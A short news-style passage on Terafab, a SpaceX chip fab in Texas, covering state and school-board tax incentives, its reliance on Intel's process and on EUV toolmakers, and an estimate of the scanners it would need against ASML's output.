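The Texas government is already giving SpaceX $30 million for Terafab from a fund for projects that might otherwise go to another state, and a local school board has approved a tax incentive. Binder expects this kind of competition, although so far it is for ordinary jobs and investment. The same process made Terafab very public, with a published notice of its cost and a public hearing on its taxes.

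For now, Terafab depends on outsiders as much as any other fab. It needs Intel's process, and its buyers have gone to Japan to ask toolmakers for delivery within months. Making 300,000 wafers a month would take about 75 EUV scanners, if each processor wafer needs 20 EUV layers and each scanner works half the time. ASML can build only about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, and it needs a Dutch export licence to ship them.
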